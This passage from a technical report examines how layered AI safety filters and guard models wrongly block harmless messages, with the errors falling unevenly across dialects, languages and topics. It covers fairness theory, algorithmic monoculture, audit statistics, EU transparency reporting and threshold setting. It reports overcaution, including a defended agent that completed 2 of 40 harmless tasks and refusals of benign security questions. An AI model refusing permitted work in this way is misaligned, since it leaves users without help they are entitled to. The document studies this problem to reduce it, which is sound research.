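$$|F_u-F_v|=|p_u-p_v|\,(2-p_u-p_v)$$

If one run of the classifier produces the largest permitted difference, the pair of runs exceeds it whenever $p_u+p_v$ is below 1. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such a violation is possible for any measure of similarity with values between "identical" and "completely different", but not that every combination is unfair.

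Safety filters fall in the range where the problem is worst. At chances of 1% and 2%, the last factor is 1.97, so a second layer almost doubles the difference. According to the paper, adding a fair classifier preserves fairness if the existing system and the new classifier each give everyone at least a 50% chance of a positive result. No usable filter meets that condition for flags on harmless messages. To keep the stack's gap within one percentage point, a deployer should therefore hold the gap in each of four independent layers to about a quarter of a point.

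The independence assumption may not hold for most filters. The theorem concerns classifiers that make random choices, but most filters give the same text the same score each time. For these filters, a person's "chance" of being flagged means the share of their harmless messages that a layer flags, and two layers may not flag those messages independently.

Dwork and Ilvento show that two groups with equal average rates can end up with unequal rates when classifiers are combined, even if the classifiers' randomness is independent. In their example, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half the other group has a 100% chance and half has a 50% chance, so both groups average 75%. After two applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have at least one acceptance. The rates stay equal if both classifiers treat everyone with the same qualifications identically.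 For a safety stack, that would mean flagging every harmless message at the same rate, which the filters in the earlier tests were far from doing.

Another of their results, which may matter more in practice, is that two equally qualified people can have different chances simply because more classifiers judge one of them. A stack of filters creates this gap whenever it sends some topics, or accounts with earlier flags, through extra checks that can block on their own. If each layer flags 1% of everyone's harmless messages, a user who passes through two layers has a false positive rate of 2.0%, and a user who passes through five has a rate of 4.9%. Each layer has the same error rate for every user, so the gap comes entirely from the routing.

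Correcting an average can also miss the people who needed the correction. Dwork and Ilvento describe employers whose job advertisements reach too few women because sellers of household goods outbid them for new mothers. The employers respond by bidding more for women in general. The advertisements then reach enough women overall, but new mothers still don't see them. Similarly, a deployer who relaxes one layer for a whole dialect could equalise the average error rate while another layer keeps blocking a particular group of that dialect's speakers.

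Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, consider a hiring process in which candidates must pass two stages to get the job. They take the ratio of two groups' pass rates among qualified candidates at each stage, and show that multiplying these ratios gives the ratio for the whole process. The result applies to an any-flag stack rather than the confirmation rule, because a harmless message in an any-flag stack has to pass every layer. In the four-layer example, B's pass rate at each layer is 0.98/0.99, or 0.990, of A's. Over four layers that gives 0.960, which matches the earlier result.

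Their result holds even if the stages aren't independent, provided that the second stage's rates come from the people who reached it and both stages are judged by the final standard of who is qualified. Bower and colleagues call the second requirement "a bit troublesome", since someone may be good at the job but have a poor résumé. Filters have the same difficulty. A word list can find its words with perfect accuracy in both groups' messages and still block more harmless messages from the group that uses those words affectionately.

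They also warn that a later stage can't always repair an unfair earlier one. If only one or two people from a minority get interviews, the employer can hire at most two people from that minority. Under the any-flag rule, a later layer can't release a message that an earlier layer has blocked, so it can equalise the rates only by blocking more of the other group's harmless messages, which helps nobody.

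Results can be much worse when later decisions depend on who is left. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages, each fair by its own test, can then produce differences of any size. In the paper's simplest case, a company picks one team at random, so everyone has the same chance, and gives everyone on that team the same score, but the score is 1 for one particular team and 0 for all the others. This result doesn't apply to most filters, because they judge each message without regard to other users, but it could apply to human review with limited capacity. If moderators sort flagged messages by language, treat all messages in a batch alike, and never get to the Thai batch, checking within each batch would reveal no unfairness.

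### When many services share a component

A user blocked by one service can try another, so for the user, multiple services work like a confirmation rule in which a message is stopped only if all of them block it. Suppose three services each wrongly block 2% of A's messages and 4% of B's. If their errors are independent, all three block 0.0008% of A's messages and 0.0064% of B's. If all three run the same guard model at the same threshold, the figures are 2% and 4%. Overlapping errors across services therefore leave the user with fewer alternatives, even though overlap between layers reduces the number of messages blocked by a single any-flag stack.

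Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for widespread reliance on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when employers compete for the same applicants, sharing an algorithm can leave the employers worse off overall, even if it is the most accurate one available and nothing unexpected happens. They mention the common concern that some applicants will be "locked out of the market", but do not model it.

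Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, developed a measure for that danger. They call it a systemic failure when every system a person deals with fails that person, and compare how often this happens with how often it would happen if failures were independent:

$$H=\frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

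A value of 1 means that failures coincide as often as chance would predict. For A's messages in the example above, a shared guard model gives $H$ = 2% / 0.0008%, or 2,500.

The team tested whether shared training data raises $H$ by training models for several prediction tasks on credit records and US census data. In one condition, all the models were trained on the same sample of people. In the other, each model had its own sample from the same source. Sharing generally raised $H$, though not in every run. Average error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so the difference in $H$ would not have shown up in accuracy figures.

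Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. For images, models trained from scratch on one dataset failed the same people more often than models built on a shared base, the opposite of what the team expected. For both images and text, training only a linear layer on top of the base led to more coinciding failures than retraining the whole model. Safety probes are often linear layers, so services that put probes on the same open model might share many false positives. The study did not test safety probes.

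In the census data, the systems clearly tended to fail the same individuals, but hardly at all the same racial groups. Comparing groups is therefore not enough to find people whom every system fails.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The study covered 11 datasets, with three services for each task. The table shows four of the datasets and includes the figure expected if the services' errors were independent, calculated from the published error rates.

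| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotion in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

On many of the datasets, all three services failed on about half of the items that the best one got wrong, so switching services would have helped with only about half of those errors.

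Improvements mostly helped people who already had a service that worked. When a service got better, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both competitors had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its earlier errors. Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 errors on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, none of them on items that both competitors had got wrong. If safety filters behave the same way, a vendor could report a falling false-positive rate for years while users blocked by every filter noticed no change. But none of these 11 datasets concerns safety filtering, and the counts include every kind of error.

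Toups and colleagues also compared skin diagnoses by prominent computer models with those by dermatologists and found that the models agreed with one another more on images of darker skin, whether they were right or wrong. Dermatologists' agreement didn't vary with skin tone. So the overlap between systems can differ by group, which makes the example with 2% and 4% possible.

Buying a filter from a different vendor may not make errors much more varied. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top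 quarter of applicants. With random rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

### Replies to the monoculture worry

Raghavan later argued against much of this worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one however employers choose, so varied algorithms would only change who is left out. Even if two firms use the same ranking, the runner-up at the first may be the top remaining candidate at the second.

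This reply is convincing for jobs but doesn't carry over to safety filters, because answering one user doesn't leave fewer answers for others. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds, more people get through when the algorithms vary. They treat that case as unrealistic for hiring, since it implies that variety creates jobs, but filters normally do compare each message with a fixed threshold.

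Their other main argument for monoculture does apply to safety filters. When one algorithm makes all the decisions, discrimination may be easier to trace and remove. If a hundred services use the same open guard model and someone finds that it over-flags Hindi, one corrected version could help users of all hundred. But the services have to install it, and until they do, users face the same error on every one.

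A second reply, from Jo (2026) in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the researcher's baseline for independence and on which models and test items are compared. Suppose one harmless message in ten mentions poisons, and three unrelated services each flag 20% of those messages and no other harmless ones. Each service then has a false-positive rate of 2%. Even if their errors on the poison messages are independent, all three block 0.08% of harmless messages, which is 100 times the 0.0008% predicted by multiplying their overall rates. This excess occurs without any shared component because some messages are more likely to trip any filter.

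Jo's objection weakens claims about causes, because a high $H$ doesn't prove that a common guard model or dataset is responsible. It matters less for who bears the errors. A toxicologist refused by three services gets no help either way, whether the services share a model or separately flag the same subject. The remedy would differ, though, since replacing a shared model would do little in the second case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) takes the more direct approach of controlling how often individually accurate models are wrong about the same case.

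### Group gaps on assembled stacks

No published study appears to have run an assembled safety stack on harmless messages from different groups and recorded what each layer did. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled a stack but didn't compare groups. Azime and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 rejected inputs in African languages about three times as often as inputs in English, but they weren't testing the stack and couldn't tell which layers caused the difference.

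Kim and colleagues came closest to collecting the necessary data when they tested filters for image generators on prompts in several dialects. They ran each filter separately on the same prompts and published no combined rate, but their results limit what that rate could be for two of the filters.

| | Standard American | African American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T alone | 15.6% | 32.4% | 2.1 |
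| LatentGuard alone | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.1 |
| Any-flag, if independent | 18.8% | 37.8% | 2.0 |
| Any-flag, possible range | 15.6–19.4% | 32.4–40.5% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Confirmation, if independent | 0.6% | 2.6% | 4.4 |

These estimates follow the same pattern as the invented examples, with a ratio near two under the any-flag rule and above four under confirmation. The range for the any-flag ratio is wide because the filters might overlap more for one dialect than for the other. For Jamaican English, the same calculation gives an any-flag rate of 14.0%, which is lower than for standard English. LatentGuard flags Jamaican English more often, but NSFW-T's lower rate more than offsets this difference. Since the prompts are public, anyone could replace these estimates with a count, although the dialect versions would still be machine translations.

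The same study offers weak evidence that shared components matter inside a pipeline. Two safeguards that work differently, PromptGuard and one that steers the image as it forms, both suppressed harmful content more strongly when the request was in Jamaican English. The researchers think this is probably because both depend on the same text encoder, the component that turns words into numbers. The effect appeared only with harmful prompts, so it isn't evidence of shared false positives.

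Even a direct measurement would need careful reading. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate-speech classifiers and found that one, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives on statements about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which are test items that exist only for some groups. When only the group named in a sentence changed, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, while differences in missed hate remained. Holding the wording fixed is the right way to test whether a layer reacts to the group's name, but it can't measure what the group's members experience, because those who use reclaimed words will keep sending them through every layer.

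## Auditing a stack for uneven blocking

A deployer can measure how often its stack blocks harmless messages from different groups. It first decides which content the policy allows, then writes test messages with members of those groups and runs them through the full stack. It then removes layers to find which ones cause the blocks.

### Deciding what should get through

Every test message needs one of three labels: allowed, inside the safety margin, or prohibited. The audit should count blocks on allowed messages separately from blocks on messages inside the margin.

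The labels have to be final before anyone runs the stack. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees that the stack blocked a question about snake venom may decide that the question belonged in the margin. Two people should label each message independently, and the audit should separately list the messages they disagree on. Policies change, so the report should state which version of the policy the labels follow.

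### Writing the test messages

Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers from each community write or check the messages. A machine-translated set tests how a stack handles translated text, which differs from what people write themselves.

Each harmless test message should have a harmful partner that looks as similar as possible. Without the harmful partners, a filter that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. In one example from Sabadin and colleagues, a 13-year-old receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". This is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but alarming from an unknown adult. Because the words are identical, the test case has to include the sender and the conversation. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so a deployer worried about those harms would have to write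 the pairs.

Some of the harmful messages should contain no slurs or other telltale words. If members of a group mix languages or write Hindi in Latin letters, the test set should include messages written that way. The deployer also needs to keep the test messages out of the training data, record who labelled them, and replace them regularly as slang changes.

Sabadin and colleagues compare each filter with individual native speakers who judged the same messages. This comparison allows for messages that people also find hard to judge, but it lowers the standard for the filter when people disagree with the labels, as they often did in French. In that case the deployer should fix the labels first.

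These difficult pairs can show that a stack confuses a dialect with harm, but not how often a speaker of that dialect would be blocked in a normal week. To estimate that rate, the audit needs a second set, made up of ordinary messages that members of the group wrote for their own purposes and agreed to share.

### Running the stack and removing layers

The test should use the production thresholds, system prompt and account settings. It should count refusals, fallbacks and useless answers separately, and include a run of the answering model without safeguards to show which refusals come from the model itself. The layers should also be tested together, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused alone.

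To find which layer caused each block, the deployer can remove one layer, rerun the same messages and see which now get through. This works well when a single layer is responsible, but it can miss cases where several layers block the same message. Suppose a stack consists of a word list, a guard model and an answering model. The deployer sends it 1,000 harmless messages from each of two groups and records every layer's result for every message.

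| Layers that flag the message | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 4 | 6 |
| Guard model only | 5 | 10 |
| Answering model only | 3 | 4 |
| Word list and guard model | 2 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 5 |
| **Total blocked** | **15** | **45** |

The stack blocks 30 more of B's messages than A's. Removing only the word list narrows the gap to 28, and removing only the guard model narrows it to 25. Removing both narrows it to 5, because most of the difference comes from messages that both layers flag. An auditor who removed only one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer mattered much.

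The deployer therefore needs to test combinations too. Four layers have 15 possible combinations and seven have 127. If every layer only passes or blocks, the deployer needs just one run that records every layer's verdict, and can then work out the results for each combination by counting, as in the table. If a layer rewrites text, the deployer needs to run each combination separately.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. With one stack of four defences, the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, compared with 32 when undefended. The team compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the same task under single defences and smaller stacks. They traced 6 failures to one defence. Another 18 appeared only when the defences were combined,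 12 occurred because one defence had changed something that another needed, and the cause of the last 2 was unclear.

Many of these failures would never appear in a log of blocks. One defence adds a string of symbols to text from outside sources to mark it as untrusted. In one task, it added them to the file number "3", and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist. In another, the agent had to copy the title "Help me". The added symbols made the title long enough for a later defence to check, and that defence deleted "Help" as a suspected command. Running the two defences in the opposite order fixed this second problem in all four attempts. A rule that depends on length could plausibly affect languages differently, since Chinese needs fewer characters than English to say the same thing.

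The breakdown of the 38 failures is approximate because the team had no category for tasks the agent couldn't complete even without defenses. The undefended agent had failed 8 of the 40 tasks, so these account for at least 6 of the 38 failures. The study also didn't compare groups of users. But it is good evidence that when layers alter text, removing them one at a time can leave most failures unexplained. One repair, which preserved information about where cleaned text had come from, raised completed tasks from 2 to 14.

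### Why production logs mislead

Production logs are a poor substitute for this work because, in an ordinary stack, the later layers never receive what the earlier ones have stopped. If the word list in the example runs first, it blocks 31 of group B's messages. The guard model then receives the other 969 and flags 10, so its false-positive rate in the log is about 1%. Its actual rate on all 1,000 messages is 3.5%. The word list also accounts for 31 of the 45 blocks in the log, although removing it would let only 6 more messages through.

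The average false positive rate can fall because heavily blocked users leave. Suppose 10 of 100 users have 20% of their harmless messages blocked, the other 90 have 1% blocked, and everyone sends the same number. The average is 2.9%. If the ten leave, it falls to 1% without any change to the filters. Some of those who stay may switch to standard English or avoid certain subjects, which would lower the recorded rate further.

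Appeals are an incomplete record too. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. That suggests more wrongful removals, but it doesn't give an error rate, because people and groups differ in how readily they appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions. That total shows that there were many errors, but it doesn't include those that nobody challenged.

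Logs are more useful if people review a random sample of the blocked messages from each group. Suppose the stack blocks 0.6% of a group's messages, and reviewers who know the dialect find that 90% of the sampled blocks were on harmless messages. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the group's false-positive rate is about 0.54% (90% of 0.6%). The deployer can also run later layers on messages that an earlier layer blocked, without releasing any answers. Neither method covers the messages that people who have left would have sent, so the deployer still needs the written test set.

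### How many messages the audit needs

If an audit finds no blocks in 300 harmless messages, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no blocks in $n$ independent messages is $(1-f)^n$, which is about 5% when $f$ is 1% and $n$ is 300. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after no blocks is about $3/n$.

Comparing two groups takes far more messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $f_A$ and $f_B$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

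$$n = 7.85\,\frac{f_A(1-f_A)+f_B(1-f_B)}{(f_A-f_B)^2}$$

| False-positive rates to tell apart | Harmless messages per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Native speakers can't realistically write 23,500 messages per group. When a stack's false positive rates are very low, difficult messages are a practical way to find out whether a problem exists, but reviewed traffic gives a better estimate of its size.

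Sabadin and colleagues calculate that an audit comparing several languages at once needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others are at 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 cases per language. Harmless and harmful messages each require this many cases, so an audit of eleven languages needs at least 4,400 messages.

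Similar test messages provide less information than independent ones. If writers make seven messages from one template by changing a name, a filter that flags one will often flag the other six. In Sabadin and colleagues' data, the harmful cases in each language came from about 20 templates, so the differences expected by chance were about 1.7 times as large as they would have been with independent cases. Such differences shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 140 cases provided about as much information as 50 independent ones. Writing more templates would have helped more than adding variations of existing ones.

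### Gaps among many groups

When an audit covers many languages, chance alone produces a large gap between the highest and lowest false-positive rates, so that gap can mislead as a summary. Suppose a stack has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the deployer tests 100 messages per language. The measured rates will have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/100}$, or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are typically about three standard errors apart, and in Sabadin and colleagues' simulations the average gap was 9.2 points.

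| Languages compared | Average gap with 100 messages each | With 400 each | With 800 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 11.1 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

A deployer who adds languages to the audit will therefore tend to report a larger gap even if the stack treats everyone equally.

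Analysts often measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. This method fails for the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which can't be negative. In the simulations, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included a true gap of zero, and they included a true gap of 10 points only 64–76% of the time.

Sabadin and colleagues credit much of this analysis to earlier work on fairness measures. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six common summaries of the differences between groups and found that all of them exaggerate. For the variance across $K$ groups, they derived the exact amount:

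$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s rate. An analyst can remove the bias by subtracting an estimate of the last term. But a bootstrap resamples data that already contain chance variation, and so adds that variation again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the estimate twice, with a small adjustment. When groups truly differed, their double-corrected intervals contained the true value 93–95% of the time, compared with 60–68% after a single correction. On US income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in a model's recall by race and by age, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

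A permutation test is better for the gap itself. The analyst shuffles the results among the languages, keeping the number of messages in each language the same, and calculates the gap again. Messages from the same template have to move together in each shuffle. Thousands of shuffles show how large a gap chance would produce. PolyGuard, one of the guard models in the eleven-language comparison, had a gap of 12.3 points between its false-positive rates, while shuffling produced an average gap of 12.6. A gap no larger than chance would produce doesn't prove equal treatment, since a small test can easily miss a real difference.

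The audit should also report the worst group's own blocking rate with a 95% Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples. If the stack blocks 15 of 100 harmless messages, the interval runs from 9.3% to 23.3%. But the analyst picked this group because its result was the worst, so its measured rate is probably too high. Testing the group again on new messages removes that bias.

Some analysts drop small groups to avoid these problems. Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise already marginalised people. If analysts keep a small group and report a wide interval, the deployer can at least see that the group needs more testing.

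### Finding the groups

To compare groups, the deployer must know which group each message came from, which can mean collecting sensitive information such as race or sexuality. The deployer can limit this collection in four main ways, each with drawbacks.

Asking people which groups they belong to is the most accurate method. The deployer can pay a panel of volunteers to describe themselves and share messages, without asking anything of other users. But volunteers may not resemble the rest of their group, since people who have been blocked repeatedly may have left or distrust the company. The answers could also do harm if they leaked, even from a small panel.

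Software can instead infer a writer's dialect from the text. This avoids having to ask writers, but it assigns people to racial or ethnic categories without their knowledge, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a stack blocks 10% of harmless messages in African American English (AAE) and 2% of others. If only half the messages the software labels AAE are actually in AAE, the measured rate is 6%, and the gap looks half as large as it is. Mistakes can also exaggerate the gap. If the software recognises AAE mainly by slang that also trips the filter, it will select the messages most likely to be blocked.

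Weighting each message by the software's confidence doesn't solve this. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the weighted estimates are biased unless the probabilities are perfectly accurate, and extends earlier work to measures such as the false-positive rate. It also gives a way to estimate a plausible range for the bias. A deployer who uses inferred dialect should report that range and check a sample of the labels with native speakers.

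Language is easier to detect and usually less sensitive. But detection is less reliable for messages that are short or mix languages, and the label "English" groups together African American English, Indian English and the English of recent learners. Country is a poor substitute for language because people in one country often speak several languages.

Grouping messages by topic requires no personal information and can reveal that a stack blocks messages about toxicology far more often than messages about cooking. It doesn't show whether the messages come from 1,000 students or 20 toxicologists. A topic classifier may also misread the same slang that the safety filter misreads and file harmless messages under "violence", where a high block rate would look reasonable.

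Routine monitoring can sensibly compare blocking by language and topic, but a paid panel is better for periodic checks of dialect and identity. Counting confirmed false positives per account can also reveal who is blocked repeatedly, whatever group they belong to.

### What platforms in the EU have to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the reporting template, which requires accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system. The false-positive rate appears only as an example of what a platform may discuss in a text field. Platforms should describe how errors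 vary between demographic groups "where possible".

The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected them for eight large platforms. If a platform calculated all three measures on one sample, they also determine the share of the sample that broke the rules, $\pi$, and the false-positive rate, $f$. With $a$ for accuracy, $c$ for precision and $r$ for recall,

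$$\pi=\frac{1-a}{1-r+r(1-c)/c}\qquad f=\frac{\pi\,r\,(1-c)}{(1-\pi)\,c}$$

The last two columns below apply these formulas to the published figures. They are approximate because of rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% | below 0.03% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most 2% | below 0.05% |
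| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 62% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% | 5.5% |

Snapchat must have calculated its precision, recall and accuracy on different samples or weighted the results differently. A precision of 94% means that wrong flags make up at most 6% of items, and a recall of 95% means that misses make up at most 5%, so at most 11% of items could be wrong. But an accuracy of 84% means that 16% were wrong.

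TikTok's 62% doesn't mean it removes most harmless videos. The figure is very sensitive to rounding and could be anything above about 40%. If the calculation applies at all, 96% of the sample broke the rules, so TikTok probably already suspected most of it. The implied shares for the other platforms range from about 1% to 75%, which suggests that some platforms measured ordinary traffic and others measured suspicious content. Readers therefore can't use these reports to rank the platforms by how often they block harmless posts.

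Many of the reports also lack results by language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave them. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. But a country figure can combine several languages, as a figure for Belgium does with Dutch, French and German.

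Davy, a former data scientist in content moderation, calls the accuracy information published under the Act so far "essentially meaningless" and argues that platforms should publish precision and recall. The template now includes both, at least for automated systems, but the results show that this isn't enough if each platform can choose its own sample. Even if platforms complied fully, the figures would leave out many of the people most at risk, because Arabic and Hindi aren't official EU languages and the required breakdown doesn't cover dialects.

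## Setting thresholds for the stack and for different groups

After an audit, a deployer knows how many harmless messages the stack blocks and which groups send them. Moving the thresholds is the quickest way to change both, since it needs no retraining. But a threshold only divides messages by score, so it can't separate a group's harmless messages from its harmful ones if the filter gives them the same scores.

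### Dividing the error budget

The error budget is the highest false-positive rate that the deployer allows for the whole stack. To divide a budget $F$ equally among $n$ independent layers that can each block, solve the any-flag formula for the rate of one layer:

$$f = 1-(1-F)^{1/n}$$

If five independent layers share a false-positive budget of 1% equally, each can flag 0.201% of harmless requests. Dividing 1% by five gives almost the same rate, 0.2%. That rate keeps the stack within budget even if the layers aren't independent, because layers that only pass or block can't together flag more than the sum of their rates. The answering model's own refusals have no threshold, so they come out of the budget first. If the model alone declines 0.3% of harmless requests, about 0.7% is left for the filters.

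A common mistake is to give each layer the false-positive budget meant for the whole stack. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a monitor for failures during automated tasks, sets a detector and a predictor to the same false-alarm rate and notes that together they could reach twice that rate. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) describe their company's stack for catching fraud in payments by AI agents. Seven detectors, each set to a 10% false-positive rate, would send 47% of legitimate traffic to review, so they set one threshold on the combined score instead. In three runs, that threshold flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of legitimate sessions, within the 10% budget.

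Two of the three runs exceeded the stricter budget of 1% for outright blocks, blocking 1.5% and 1.9% of legitimate sessions. Many legitimate sessions were tied at the highest score, and a threshold above that score would have blocked nothing. Word lists and models that rate texts from 1 to 5 have the same limitation. If the smallest possible step in such a layer's false positive rate is 2%, an engineer can't tune it to 0.2%.

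### Setting the thresholds together

Splitting the false-positive budget equally between layers leaves part of it unused when the layers flag the same messages. With two independent layers and a budget of 1%, each layer can flag 0.5% of harmless traffic. If their flags have a correlation of 0.5, each can flag 0.67%, because more of its flags fall on messages that the other layer also blocks.

An engineer can use the whole 1% false-positive budget without estimating correlations between layers. The engineer first runs every layer on the same large sample of harmless traffic. For each message, the engineer finds the share of the sample that scored at least as high on each layer, and keeps the smallest share. If only 0.1% of the sample scored at least as high as a message on its most suspicious layer, that message gets 0.1%. The engineer then picks the cutoff that flags exactly 1% of the sample.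 That cutoff is about 0.2% with five independent layers and 1% with five identical ones.

This division still treats every layer as equally useful. A better one puts each part of the budget where it prevents the most harm. The numbers in the next table are invented. Each is the number of harmful requests that an extra 0.1 percentage points of budget would stop, weighted by severity.

| Extra budget | Weapons filter | Fraud filter | Insult filter |
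|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1 points | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Second 0.1 points | 25 | 20 | 3 |
| Third 0.1 points | 15 | 10 | 2 |

Dividing 0.6 points equally among the three filters prevents 143 units of harm. Giving 0.3 each to the weapons and fraud filters prevents 160 and leaves nothing for the insult filter, so the deployer can remove it. The table should count only harmful requests that no other layer would stop, because otherwise a layer that duplicates another will look valuable. Duplication is common enough that Karne found no pair of monitors that beat the best single monitor under a shared 1% budget when either one could flag.

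Any choice of threshold implies severity weights, even if nobody writes them down. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for Google's cyber-misuse probes, they explicitly gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, so one percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten percentage points of misses. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, that equates about 10,000 blocked harmless requests with 10 missed attacks, or 1,000 false positives with each missed attack. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same weights would equate 10,000 false positives with each missed attack.

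Kramár and colleagues gave harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of only 2 because they consider occasional flags on them acceptable. The weight had no effect on the threshold, since the data they used to choose the threshold contained no such questions. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. A deployer who wants to protect security staff from false positives has to include their messages in the sample used to set the threshold.

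### Tuned on one sample, used on another

Joint tuning can look better than it is. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a three-threshold filter on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words. The filter blocks prompts with high scores and passes those with low scores. For scores in between, the answering model writes a reply, and the filter blocks the reply if it scores too high.

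| Setting | Harmless questions refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Three thresholds, round numbers | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Three thresholds, tuned together | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| One tuned threshold on the prompt, no check of the reply | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Tuning the three thresholds together stopped more harmful prompts without refusing any more harmless questions. But one well-chosen threshold did better than three thresholds set to round numbers, so the reply check added less than a percentage point. At the original settings, the check blocked replies to seven prompts labelled harmful and to six harmless questions, including "How do I stage a massacre for a TV show?" Without it, the system would have refused 1.6% of the harmless questions instead of 4.0%. These results make the reply check a candidate for removal.

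Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose and tested these thresholds on the same prompts. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts, allowing refusals of at most 10% of harmless questions, the system refused 14 of the 100 harmless questions in the remaining 40%. With so few questions, chance could explain the excess. But a search through thousands of combinations tends to pick settings that happen to suit the tuning sample, so refusals on new prompts usually exceed the limit. The tuned settings had also stopped using the reply check.

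Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless cases a deployer needs to guarantee that a threshold stays within its false-positive budget, using the same arithmetic as for an audit that finds no blocks. At 95% confidence, a 5% budget requires 59 independent cases, a 1% budget requires 299, and a layer's share of 0.2% requires 1,497. With exactly the minimum number, the threshold must be set at the highest score in the sample, which may be so high that the filter catches very little. One of Gao's monitors had a ranking quality of 0.92 but detected none of 38 harmful cases at its 5% threshold.

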